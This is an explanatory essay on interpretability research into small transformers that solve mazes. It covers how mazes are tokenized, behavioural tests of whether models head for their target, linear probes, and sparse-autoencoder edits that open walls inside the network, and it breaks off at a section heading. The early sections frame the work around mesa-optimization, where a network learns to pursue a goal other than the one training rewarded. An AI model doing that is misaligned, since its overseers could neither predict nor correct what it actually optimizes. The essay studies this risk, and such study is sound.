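# Goal and target-position representations in transformers trained to solve mazes

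## The maze task, the models and the question about their targets

A maze-solving transformer is a small neural network with the same design as the GPT language models. It takes a maze as text and outputs a path through it. The text lists the connections between cells, then gives a starting cell and a target, the cell where the path must end. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use mazes because a computer can generate millions of them, the correct answer is always known, and mistakes in a path are easy to see on a drawing.

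Their best-supported finding is that some of these networks build an internal representation of the maze's layout, called a world representation. There is less evidence about the target. A network that solves mazes reliably has to use the target somewhere, because the same maze with a different target has a different answer. But this doesn't show where the information enters the computation, whether it guides each turn, or whether someone could redirect the path by changing it inside the network.

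### Where the work came from

The research began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research on risks from AI. The cohort ran from March to June 2023, according to a team member's page, *Maze Solving Transformer Models*. According to its proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, the project aimed to work out how transformers search on toy tasks, find out how to retarget that search, and look for scaling laws for such tasks. Search here means weighing possible future steps before settling on the next one, rather than applying a rule of thumb. A few months earlier, NicholasKees and janus (2022) had discussed in *Searching for Search* how one might look for such a process in transformers. Michael Ivanitskiy, who later led the maze project, commented on a draft of that post.

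A worry about mesa-optimization motivated this, the possibility that training produces a network that itself optimizes for something other than what the training rewarded. The discussion under the team's introductory post, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, gives the example of a network trained only on mazes with the target in the top right corner. It might learn to head for that corner and fail as soon as the target moved. That failure would be easy to see in a maze. A follow-up proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, treated internal goal representations as a separate subject but left open "whether they exist at all". A poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, still listed as unsettled whether the structures found inside the networks play a causal role and whether one can retarget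 a network to a different goal.

### From maze to tokens

The team wrote its own software for the mazes, which Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. A later paper on the same library, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), *maze-dataset*, contains a 3×3 maze small enough to write out in full. Each cell has a row and a column number, and a line marks an open connection:

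```
(0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1)---(1,2)
                  |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

Suppose the path has to run from (1,0) to (2,0). A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary, and in the format that the main studies use every cell is a single token. The maze then becomes a sequence with four regions:

- connections: (1,1) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (2,1) ;
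- origin: (1,0)
- target: (2,0)
- path: (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)

A marker token opens each region and another closes it. Each connection takes four tokens (cell, connector, cell, semicolon), so this maze takes 50 tokens, 41 of them up to and including the marker that opens the path. Walls are represented only by connections missing from the list. The library shuffles the list for every maze, so the order of the connections provides no information about the route.

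The network is trained on whole sequences. In testing, it receives everything before the path and generates the rest one token at a time, until it emits the marker that closes the path. A whole path generated this way is called a rollout. The software doesn't stop the network from stepping through a wall or jumping across the grid, so if its paths respect the maze, it learned to do this in training.

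### What the network computes

The network first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. Training shapes these vectors, and at the outset nothing in the vocabulary relates (2,0) to its neighbour (2,1) any more than to a semicolon. From then on the network keeps one vector per position in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

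$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{(attention heads)} + \text{(feed-forward part)}.$$

The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights $a_{ij}$ over the sequence, which sum to one, and adds to position $i$ the mixture

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W x_j,$$

where $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. Two things about a head are therefore open to inspection: which positions get the weight, and what $W$ carries over from them. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the latest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and in a rollout the token with the highest logit becomes the next one in the path.

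The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is causal masking, which means that a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The connection list comes before the target, so nothing the network computes at the list's positions, including any record of the layout, can depend on which cell is the target. In the 3×3 example, the target appears at position 39, so the network can combine the connections with the target only there, at the marker that closes the target region, at the marker that opens the path, or later along the path.

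The token (2,0) occurs twice in the prompt, once in the connection list and once between the markers that identify it as the target. Both occurrences have the same embedding, so an experimenter who finds a head attending to the target cell has to check which occurrence it attends to.

### How the training mazes are made, and where the target matters

Most of the training mazes are generated by randomized depth-first search, as documented in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation*. The program starts at a random cell and keeps a stack of cells to return to. It takes the top cell off the stack and, if that cell has unvisited neighbours, picks one at random, opens the wall between them and continues from there. When it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier cell that still has unvisited neighbours. It finishes when the stack is empty. The resulting maze connects every cell without loops, so there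 is exactly one route between any two cells that does not double back. The library draws the origin and target at random from the connected cells, which rules out the top-right-corner shortcut, and finds the shortest path between them with the A* search algorithm.

Two variants matter for the later experiments. In forkless mazes, the program never returns to earlier cells, so the maze is a single winding corridor. The other variant adds loops by building a maze with depth-first search and then giving every possible connection an extra chance (10% in the experiments) of being open. A 6×6 grid has 60 possible connections and a loop-free maze uses 35 of them, so this opens two or three more on average.

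In a loop-free maze, most of a path can be right without any use of the target. If the target in the earlier 3×3 maze changes from (2,0) to (0,2), the first four steps stay the same, because there is only one way onward from (1,0) until the path reaches (1,2). There it can go up to (0,2) or down to (2,2), and the correct choice depends only on the target. A cell like this, with more than one way onward, is a fork. Removing a fork cell from a loop-free maze would split the maze into separate pieces, and the correct turn is toward the piece that contains the target. To choose that turn, the network has to combine the target's coordinates with the maze's connections, or with some good substitute for them.

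The origin also counts as a fork if it has more than one connection, because the path did not arrive through any of them. So even a maze with no other forks requires one choice, at the first step, if the origin lies partway along the corridor.

Besides forks, the target matters for stopping. If it were (0,1), the path from (1,0) should end after two steps, although the corridor goes on. At every cell, then, the network has to settle whether the path has arrived. (At a dead end it could get this right with no target at all, there being nowhere left to go.)

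The correct paths for all 72 possible pairs of origin and target in this maze contain 216 steps in total, and 130 of them are forced. A network that followed corridors perfectly but had no information about the target would get those 130 right, plus some of the remaining 86 by luck. A high average score over path steps is therefore weak evidence that the target has any effect, so the steps out of forks have to be scored separately. The library has an option, described in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.tokenization*, that writes only the forking points into the path and leaves the cells between them implicit.

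In a maze with loops, a turn away from the shortest path may still lead to the target by a longer route. Two paths may also tie for shortest, in which case A* returns one of them arbitrarily. A network that finds the other has solved the maze, but its path doesn't match the stored answer.

### The networks

Two papers from the team supply most of the trained networks for these questions. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on two, nicknamed hallway and jirpy. Hallway has 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on 3 million mazes without forks. Jirpy has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on 5 million mazes with forks, which it solves much more often than hallway does. (A table in the paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts, but the layer sizes fit the figures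 given here.) Hallway was trained to predict every token in the sequence, including the shuffled connections, while jirpy was trained to predict only the path.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) study two larger networks, Stan and Terry, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Each has 6 layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry solves 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the sequence. Stan learns a vector for each position, whereas Terry uses a rotary scheme, which builds relative position into the attention weights. Both were trained only on loop-free mazes placed inside a 7×7 grid.

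### Four claims about the target

"The network represents its target" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. In rising order of strength:

1. The target can be decoded: a simple classifier can tell from the network's activations which cell it is.
2. Some component reads it: the output of an attention head, or of another part of the network, depends on that information.
3. It changes the chosen turn: altering the information changes which way the path goes at a fork.
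4. Replacing it redirects the path: with the prompt left as it was, swapping in the internal record of another target produces a path that keeps to open connections, reaches the new cell and stops there.

The target is easy to decode in this format. At position 39 of the example, the embedding of (2,0) is present before any layer has run, so a classifier could succeed there even on an untrained network. Success at the marker that opens the path would mean more, because that marker has the same embedding in every maze and a head must have copied something about the target to it. Even then, later parts of the network may not use the copy. Work on the maze's layout has met this difficulty in practice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues could decode the connections but left causal tests for later. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to alter a network's behaviour through such decoded directions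 did not work, and that their own succeeded only after they isolated the features in a different way.

A component can also read the target without affecting any turn, because the model needs the target to determine when to stop. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a head in the hallway model that attends to the marker just after the target, and suggested that it might help with turns at forks, with recognizing the end of the path, or both. If the head served only for stopping, its output could vary with the target along the whole path without changing any turn. Another head might also carry the same information, in which case this one would make no difference on its own.

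The hardest step is from changing a turn to redirecting a path. Suppose an experimenter erases the target information when the path has reached (1,2), and the network now goes up instead of down. This shows that the information affected the turn, but not that anything steered the path toward (0,2), because a network choosing at random between two exits would go up about half the time. In a larger maze, the new path would also have to take every later fork correctly and stop at the new target.

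A failure to redirect the path is also hard to interpret. The network may store copies of the target at several positions, so that if one is replaced, the others still determine the path. Or it may work out the route early and store the turns, so that replacing the target at the fork is too late to change the path, even though the target did determine the turn. Editing the target in the prompt avoids both problems, but it can't establish the fourth claim, because any network that solves mazes will give a different path for a different prompt, however it represents the target.

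## Measuring from behaviour whether a model heads for the target

A model's paths give evidence about whether it heads for the target, even before anyone looks inside the network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested hallway, their small model for forkless mazes, and jirpy, their larger one for forking mazes, on 256 held-out mazes of each kind, with one rollout per maze. They scored each rollout on three criteria. A rollout reaches the target if it ends there, whatever came before. It is valid if it never passes through a wall, even if it doubles back or ends in the wrong place. It is exactly correct if it follows the shortest path cell for cell.

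They also scored single tokens by giving the model the correct path up to some point and checking only its next token. The two most relevant scores here are for the first step out of the origin and for the end marker once the path reaches the target.

| Mazes | Model | Exactly correct | Valid | Target reached | First step right | Stop right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 forkless | hallway | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
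| 6×6 forkless | jirpy | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 6×6 depth-first | hallway | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
| 6×6 depth-first | jirpy | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 99.6% |
| 6×6 with loops | hallway | 24.2% | 49.6% | 92.6% | 66.4% | 100.0% |
| 6×6 with loops | jirpy | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| 7×7 depth-first | hallway | 36.7% | 41.4% | 76.6% | 65.6% | 100.0% |
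| 7×7 depth-first | jirpy | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% | 60.2% | 100.0% |
| 7×7 with loops | hallway | 17.6% | 74.2% | 28.9% | 66.8% | 99.6% |
| 7×7 with loops | jirpy | 21.1% | 26.6% | 98.4% | 54.3% | 100.0% |

### Arriving through walls

On 6×6 depth-first mazes, jirpy reached the target in 99.2% of rollouts, but only 84.0% of rollouts were valid, so at least 15% must have reached the target by going through a wall. For hallway, whose training mazes had no forks, the figure is at least 57%. The gap between the two rates is widest for jirpy on 7×7 mazes, which are bigger than the 6×6 areas its training mazes filled. It still reached the target in 98.4% of them, but under 30% of its paths were valid.

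One explanation is that the model steers the path toward the target, even through walls. Another is that it has learned the format of the training paths, which all end with the cell given between the target markers, followed by the end marker. It could then get the last two tokens right by copying, wherever the path had reached. Ivanitskiy and colleagues remark that the output is often an invalid path followed by the target and the end marker, which both explanations predict.

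The two explanations predict different illegal steps. If the model heads for the target, illegal steps should occur all along the path and mostly bring it closer to the target. If the model just copies the target's position into its output, the path should wander and then jump to the target, perhaps across half the grid. The published scores count a step through one wall the same as a jump across the maze, so they don't show which explanation is right.

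In some of the example drawings, the path runs into a dead end and then continues to the target anyway. This is only weak evidence of copying, because a dead end leaves the model few options. Training paths never jump, never double back and always end at the target. After a wrong turn in a loop-free maze, no continuation can follow all three rules. The rollouts suggest that the model usually jumps in this situation, which is little evidence of what guided its earlier turns.

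The copying explanation doesn't fully account for hallway's behaviour. On 7×7 mazes with loops, 74.2% of its rollouts were valid but only 28.9% reached the target, so at least 45% followed open connections and ended somewhere else. If hallway does copy the target at the end of a path, it doesn't do so in every kind of maze.

Experiments show that at least one transformer favours moves towards its target. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Given an origin and a destination, the models output turns such as N or SW. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of one of these models, which they call TaxiGPT. They found a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which they call a goal compass, and which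 favours moves that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Separate mechanisms can therefore steer a model towards its target and keep its moves legal, so a network could represent the target's direction well but the walls poorly.

TaxiGPT outputs directions rather than places, so it can't reach the target by copying it. Having a maze model output moves instead of cells would likewise rule out copying as an explanation for reaching the target.

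### Turning and stopping

The single-token scores separately test whether the model uses the target to choose its first step and to decide when to stop. On 6×6 depth-first mazes, jirpy took the right first step 86.7% of the time and produced the end marker at the right place 99.6% of the time. It also gave the correct next cell at 99.2% of randomly chosen points along the path, so its stopping score can't be explained by always stopping, which would score 100%. To stop at the right place and continue elsewhere, it has to use the target (or recognize dead ends, which covers only some cases).

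The models stop correctly more often than they turn correctly. On 7×7 depth-first mazes, jirpy's stopping score was 100.0%, but its first step was right only 60.2% of the time. Hallway shows the same pattern on every kind of forking maze in the table. Beckmann and colleagues report that TaxiGPT also has a separate feature for being at the destination, which it uses to end the route.

This also makes the arrival score less impressive. If a model emits the end marker only after the target token, then every completed rollout ends on the target, whatever path it took.

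Jirpy's errors on 6×6 depth-first mazes are concentrated at the first step. The percentages correspond to 34 wrong first steps and 45 rollouts that were not exactly correct. If both counts come from the same 256 mazes, about three quarters of the failures began with a wrong first step. The origin is often a fork, while most later steps are forced.

### How well a walker can do without the target

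A score of 86.7% means little without a comparison. The research plan in *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* proposes a walker that obeys the walls, never doubles back and turns at random at forks. If the forks on the correct path have $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_m$ ways onward, its chance of taking every turn correctly is

$$\frac{1}{k_1}\cdot\frac{1}{k_2}\cdots\frac{1}{k_m}.$$

With three two-way forks on the route, its chance of reaching the target is 1/8. It does surprisingly well when there are fewer forks. In the 3×3 maze of the previous section, it would solve 46% of all origin-target pairs, provided it stops when it reaches the target.

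Ivanitskiy and colleagues plotted the performance of a random walker of this kind and their two models, jirpy and hallway, against path length. Jirpy's performance stayed roughly level as paths got longer, whereas hallway solved some very short mazes and struggled with longer ones. The number of forks would be a better axis, because a long corridor doesn't reduce the random walker's chance of success.

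A walker that doesn't know the target can do better than turning at random by always stepping toward the larger part of the maze, where most targets are. If origins and targets are equally likely to be anywhere, this rule gets the first step right at least 75% of the time in any loop-free maze (82% in the 3×3 example). Jirpy's 86.7% on 6×6 depth-first mazes is only modestly better, and Hallway's 71.5% on forkless mazes, the type it was trained on, is worse. The first-step scores alone therefore can't show that either model turns toward its target.

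Whole paths are a harder test, because a walker without target information succeeds only if the target happens to lie on the route it takes. Its best policy is to take the longest route from its origin. In a 36-cell maze that is a single corridor, the longer side of the origin contains on average about 76% of the other cells, so the walker can succeed on at most that share of origin–target pairs. Forks in a loop-free maze lower this limit by putting more cells off the route.

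In a sample of 256, Jirpy solved 82.4% of the 6×6 depth-first mazes exactly. That is nearly three standard errors above 76%, so at least some of its turns on these mazes very probably depend on the target. The same goes for Stan and Terry, later models by Spies and colleagues, which both solve over 94% of their mazes. Jirpy's 29.3% on 7×7 depth-first mazes and hallway's scores on all forking mazes are far below the limit. These scores are compatible with turns that ignore the target entirely, but they don't prove that the turns do so.

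### Prompts that differ only in the target

A more direct test is to prompt the model twice with the same maze and origin but with targets down different branches of a fork. The experimenter supplies the shared path up to the fork and records the next token under each prompt. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ran one rollout per maze, so their scores contain no such pairs.

The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so if its turns don't depend on the target, it turns the same way both times and gets at most one right. Its score for getting both right is therefore zero, even if it always picks the larger branch. A walker that flips a coin at a two-way fork gets both right a quarter of the time.

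A model can pass many such pairs by always taking the exit nearer to the target in a straight line. The test should therefore include pairs on which this rule fails. In the 3×3 maze, for example, the origin could be (0,0) and the two targets (1,0) and (2,0). Both targets lie straight below the origin, but (1,0) is a dead end, so the only path to (2,0) starts to the right. A model that follows the straight-line rule would step down for both targets, which is wrong for (2,0).

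Both targets should also be about equally far from the fork. Beckmann and colleagues swapped only the destination in TaxiGPT's input and found that its internal signal for the taxi's current position weakened in 87% of cases. They link this to distance because the signal is generally weaker when the destination is far away. A weak signal also makes illegal moves more likely. Swapping in a distant target could therefore change the path by weakening the network's position signal, and the experimenter might mistake this for a response to the target's location.

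Prompt pairs can show that the target affects which way the model turns, but not how the network combines the target with the maze layout. Linear probes can decode the layout from jirpy's activations, but not clearly from hallway's.

### Forcing a wrong turn

The experimenter can also push the path off course and see whether the model corrects it. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of their taxi models' turns with other legal ones. The models often failed to get back on course, although the one trained on random walks recovered more often than those trained on shortest paths.

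At each move, Beckmann and colleagues forced each model, with probability 0.75, to take its least likely legal turn, until it had just enough moves left to reach the destination. The model trained on random walks still arrived in 63.1% of rides. A model of the same size trained on slightly perturbed shortest paths arrived in 0.2%, and a smaller one trained on exact shortest paths never did.

The shortest-path models do use the destination, through a working goal compass. When the experimenters set the compass to a chosen direction, the routes followed that direction with a median error of 23° for the perturbed-path model and 26° for the other, against 18° for the random-walk model. But the shortest-path models lack a reliable representation of where the taxi is. Even in the random-walk model, some failures come from losing the taxi's position. Adding the correct position back in after every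 move raised that model's success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%.

Maze models are also handicapped by their training data. After a forced wrong turn in a depth-first maze, the only legal way to the target is to turn around, and the loop-free mazes used to train jirpy and hallway contain no example of that. But the random walks in the taxi data often overshoot the destination and loop back. So if a maze model turns around and then goes to the target, this is strong evidence that the target guides it. Continuing into a dead end or jumping through a wall is very weak evidence either way, because a model that uses the target at every fork could do the same.

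A model can apparently also learn to find paths well without learning to detect the error. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, compared graph models trained only on correct paths with models that also learned to output an abort token after an impossible step. Choosing the next node requires the current node and the target, while detecting an impossible step requires comparing the current node with the previous one. Their larger models trained only on correct paths gave the previous node 0.88 times as much attention as an average earlier node, and abort training raised this to 2.52 times. Restarting the path whenever the model output the abort token also made its planning more reliable, in both mazes and graphs.

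Mazes with loops allow a fairer test, because the experimenter can force the path onto the longer side of a loop and the model can still reach the target without turning around. Jirpy's ordinary rollouts suggest that this test is worth trying. On 6×6 mazes with loops, every rollout reached the target and 87.1% were valid, but only 70.7% matched the stored shortest path. So in 42 of the 256 mazes, jirpy reached the target by a valid route other than the stored one. Some of these routes may tie for shortest and some may double back, but any that went the long way around would show that jirpy can still find the target after leaving the shortest path.

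## Decoding the maze from the activations and testing whether it is used

Most published work on the internals of maze-solving transformers concerns the maze's layout rather than the target. Researchers first decoded the maze from the activations, and later showed that editing the activations could make the path go through a wall. The later work used different models and a different method, for reasons that also matter to anyone who wants to edit the target.

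### One probe for each side of each cell

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for the walls with linear probes. A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation vector, which the experimenter fits to examples with known answers. They took the residual stream at the marker that opens the path, the last token of the prompt, and trained a separate probe for every layer, every cell and each of the cell's four sides. If $R_l$ is the vector at that marker in layer $l$, and $p_l(x,y,d)$ is the probe for side $d$ of cell $(x,y)$, the probe predicts a wall whenever

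$$R_l \cdot p_l(x,y,d) > 0.5.$$

For jirpy's 12 layers and a 6×6 grid, this takes 12 × 36 × 4 = 1,728 probes. If a probe succeeds, one fixed direction in the activations corresponds to the probe's wall, whatever the rest of the maze looks like. Every inner wall has two probes at each layer, one for the cell on either side, and their predictions can differ.

Each token's embedding is the same in every maze, so any information about walls at this marker must have come from the connection list through attention heads. Training does give the cells' embeddings some spatial structure. In hallway, cells close together on the grid tend to have similar embeddings, so the embeddings reflect the layout of the grid but not its walls.

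In the jirpy model, the probes worked best at layer 2 and less well in later layers. With the layer 2 probes, Ivanitskiy's team could reconstruct a whole maze from a single vector of 256 numbers, though with some walls missing and others wrongly added.

### What a constant guess scores

A high accuracy for these probes can mislead, because many of the answers are easy. A 6×6 maze has 36 × 4 = 144 cell sides. Of these, 24 lie on the outer edge and are always walls, which, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, inflates the accuracy there. The other 120 sides belong to the 60 possible connections, each counted from both ends. A loop-free maze that joins all 36 cells opens exactly 35 of them. Probes that ignored the activations altogether, and always predicted a wall on the outer edge and an opening everywhere else, would therefore score

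$$\frac{24 + 2 \cdot 35}{144} = \frac{94}{144} \approx 65\%.$$

An accuracy of 80% is mediocre by this standard. It falls to 76% when the outer edge is excluded, compared with 58% for the constant guess. An accuracy of 90% falls to 88% on the inner sides, which means about seven wrong connections out of 60 per maze.

The baseline is higher for mazes with fewer openings. A corridor through 20 of the 36 cells has 19 connections, so predicting a wall everywhere is right for 74% of the sides. Probe accuracies on hallway's forkless mazes therefore can't be compared directly with those on jirpy's forking mazes.

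Even on an untrained network, the probes would probably score above 65%. Before training, attention weights are roughly even, so each head adds to the marker roughly the average of all the tokens in the prompt. A cell appears in the connection list once for each of its open sides. In the 3×3 maze of the first section, (1,2) appears three times and (2,0) once. The average therefore reflects how many walls each cell has, though not which sides they are on, and a linear probe could use this to beat the constant guess. Fitting the same probes to the network before training would give a fairer baseline.

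### Models without a decodable maze

Hallway has no clear linear representation of the maze at this marker. On their poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the task. They say that models form a world representation if they have to solve mazes, but not if they only have to follow corridors. This is plausible, because a corridor requires only one choice of direction, at the origin. But hallway is also smaller than jirpy and was trained to predict more than the path, and either difference could explain the result.

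They also examined a larger set of models with different sizes and training times. Five of these solved mazes well and also let probes decode the maze walls with over 90% accuracy. The probes worked best at layer 2 in four of the five and at layer 3 in the other. In models that performed poorly, the maze often became decodable only in later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%. Some models solved mazes well even though the probes could not decode the maze from them. The probes could decode it from the very best models, and jirpy ranked first in both maze-solving and probe accuracy.

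A model could solve mazes well even if probes cannot decode the whole maze from its activations. The connection list stays available throughout the rollout, so the network could look up the current cell's neighbours at each step without collecting the whole maze in one place. At a fork, it also has to work out which branch contains the target, but the information for that could be spread over many positions, and probes at a single marker would miss it.

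Probes can also miss a representation whose format the experimenter didn't expect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an 8-layer transformer trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions. The model represents the board by the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules of Sudoku apply, rather than cell by cell as a human analyst would expect. A maze model might likewise represent which cells belong to the same branch. This would help the model at forks but make single walls hard for a probe to read.

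### The maze becomes readable as the model improves

To find out when the representation forms, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained new probes on copies of the two models saved during training. Jirpy's probe accuracy rose most in the periods when its maze-solving improved most sharply. The workshop version of the study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, also reports that the representation forms as generalization rises sharply. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen examples improves abruptly during training. They call this timing suggestive but incomplete evidence that the representation affects the model's behaviour.

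This evidence is incomplete because both improvements could have a common cause. Suppose that, at some stage, certain heads learn to pair up the two cells of each connection. The paths would improve because each next cell has to be a neighbour of the current one. The walls might also become readable at the marker because the same heads operate at every position in the sequence. The two curves would then rise together even if the network never used the marker's copy of the maze.

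The network may not need the copy at this marker. The token after the marker is always the origin, which the prompt supplies, so predicting it requires no information about the walls. Jirpy gets that token right in 100.0% of 6×6 depth-first mazes. The copy can affect the path only if later positions attend back to the marker.

Another measurement used the Tuned Lens at the positions where the model does choose its next cell. This method trains, for each layer, a linear map from that layer's activations to those of the final layer, to show which next token the activations favour partway through the computation. Across 50 of jirpy's rollouts, cells connected to the current one gained probability relative to other adjacent cells after layer 2, close to where the probes read the maze best. This fits the idea that the model uses the layout from about that point on, but it is still a correlation.

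### A quantity can be decodable and unused

The general objection to probes is that a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give an unusually clear example from arithmetic. They trained transformers to take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to output that digit of $N$ written in base $B$. Positions count from the right, starting at zero. In base 7, for example, 30 is written 42, so the digit at position 1 is 4. A formula gives the answer:

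$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

A network could follow the formula by computing the power, dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. Three networks trained on the task averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out from training. Linear probes at the $D$ token predicted the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A linear prediction from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.50. The network may therefore compute the quotient at this position and pass it on to the positions that produce the answer.

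To test whether the network uses the quotient that a probe can read at the $D$ token, Darade and Thorat ran the network on one prompt but replaced what the output positions received from that token with what they would have received under a second prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. When the second prompt differed only in $N$, the token's activations came from a calculation with a different quotient, so a network that relied on the quotient there should have changed its answer. It kept the original answer in 100% of cases, and did the same when only $B$ differed. When only $D$ differed, it switched to the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer therefore depends on this token only for the value of $D$.

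Some of the quotient's decodability doesn't come from training, because the probes could already read it quite well in the same networks before training. Training did improve the readings, but Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A calculation that the output positions need may therefore also run at other positions, where it has no effect on the answer. They don't rule out that the output positions compute a quotient themselves from the three inputs. A search for the most important attention routes supported this possibility. Networks restricted to about 20% of the possible routes still got 93.40% of answers right, and in these routes $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly separately.

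The maze decoded from jirpy's last prompt token could likewise be unused. Darade and Thorat's design could also test this. The experimenter would give the path positions the marker's contents from a run on a different maze, keep everything else the same, and check which maze's walls the path avoids.

### How Stan and Terry collect the connections

Spies and colleagues ran causal tests on a maze representation in work presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop. They used Stan and Terry, their best model for each of the two ways of encoding position. They examined the semicolon that closes each connection in the list, rather than the final marker.

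The first connection in the 3×3 maze is "(1,1) ↔ (1,2) ;". Here (1,2) is one token before the semicolon and (1,1) is three tokens before it. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolons to one or both of these positions. Each head transforms what it attends to with its own matrix $W$ and copies the result to the semicolon, so together the heads can bring both cells of the connection there.

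Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard. One attends mainly to cells whose row and column numbers have an even sum, such as (1,1), and another to those with an odd sum, such as (1,2). The third also attends mostly to odd cells, sometimes in place of the second. Neighbouring cells are never both even or both odd, so every connection has one of each, and this division doesn't depend on which cell the list gives first. The matrices match the attention pattern, as each produces longer vectors for the cells its head mainly attends to. Terry's heads follow a less regular pattern.

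From about position 100 in the prompt, however, Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the previous connection instead of the current one. A full 5×5 maze, one of the two kinds in Stan's training data, has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens. Only the larger training mazes had connections beyond that point, which may be related to the shift.

### Finding a feature for each connection

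To find out how the network stores the result, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream after the first layer. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the standard form,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

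$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The penalty pushes the SAE to describe each vector with few features. The vectors had 512 numbers, and the SAEs had four times as many features. On average, about 21 features were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. With an SAE, unlike a wall probe, the experimenter doesn't have to specify in advance what to look for.

Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the models' behaviour unchanged, which suggests that the features contain the information that the later layers use. One supporting measurement, the average error per token, is weaker evidence for Terry than for Stan. Terry's error was 8.18 both with and without the replacement, but replacing the activations with zeros raised it only to 8.52. The corresponding figures for Stan are 6.35 and 8.61.

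An SAE's features come without labels, so the researchers had to find out which ones correspond to connections. They first compared the features in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked only in some cases, because changing a connection can also change the correct path, and with it any features that help represent the path. They then trained decision trees, which make predictions by comparing feature values with a series of thresholds. The trees used the features at a semicolon to predict whether a given connection had just appeared. The researchers used 10,000 examples for each connection, half with it and half without.

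In Terry, a single feature was nearly enough to identify each connection, while in Stan the trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

The features matched the separate analysis of the heads. For each head, the researchers replaced its output at the semicolon with its average output in mazes without the connection, then measured the effect on the connection's features. The features responded to the heads expected to build them. In Stan, the effects showed the same chessboard pattern, while in Terry the heads' roles were harder to separate.

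### Opening a wall inside the model

With a feature for each connection, Spies and colleagues could change the maze inside the network while leaving the prompt as it was. To open a wall, they:

1. ran the network on the prompt up to the end of the first layer;
2. converted the activations at the semicolons into SAE features;
3. raised the feature for the missing connection, at every semicolon, to the highest value it had reached in a small sample of data;
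4. rebuilt the activations from the edited features, put them back and let the network generate a path.

They had to use every semicolon because a connection that is missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own.

In the 3×3 maze, for example, an experimenter could open the wall between (1,0) and (2,0), which would shorten the path from (1,0) to (2,0) from seven steps to one. In their illustrated example, Spies's team switched on Terry's feature 250, which represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and the generated path changed accordingly.

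They repeated this on 200 examples for each connection and also tried the reverse, setting a connection's feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as though it were in the edited maze, and scored only mazes the model had solved before the edit. In Stan, 35% of the added connections worked and none of the removals did.

The 35% success rate is unlikely to come from chance errors, because the unedited model respected the walls in these examples. The rate may be low partly because the edit is crude. It marks every semicolon in the list with the extra connection, although each semicolon already belongs to another connection. A useful control would switch on the feature for a different wall and count how often the path still goes through the first one. This would show whether the new route depends on the particular feature or whether any large disturbance can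 produce it.

The size of the edit also matters. Raising every feature to the same value of 10 was mostly less effective than raising each feature to its own highest value. An edit to the right feature may therefore fail only because it made the feature too weak or too strong.

### Why adding connections works better than removing them

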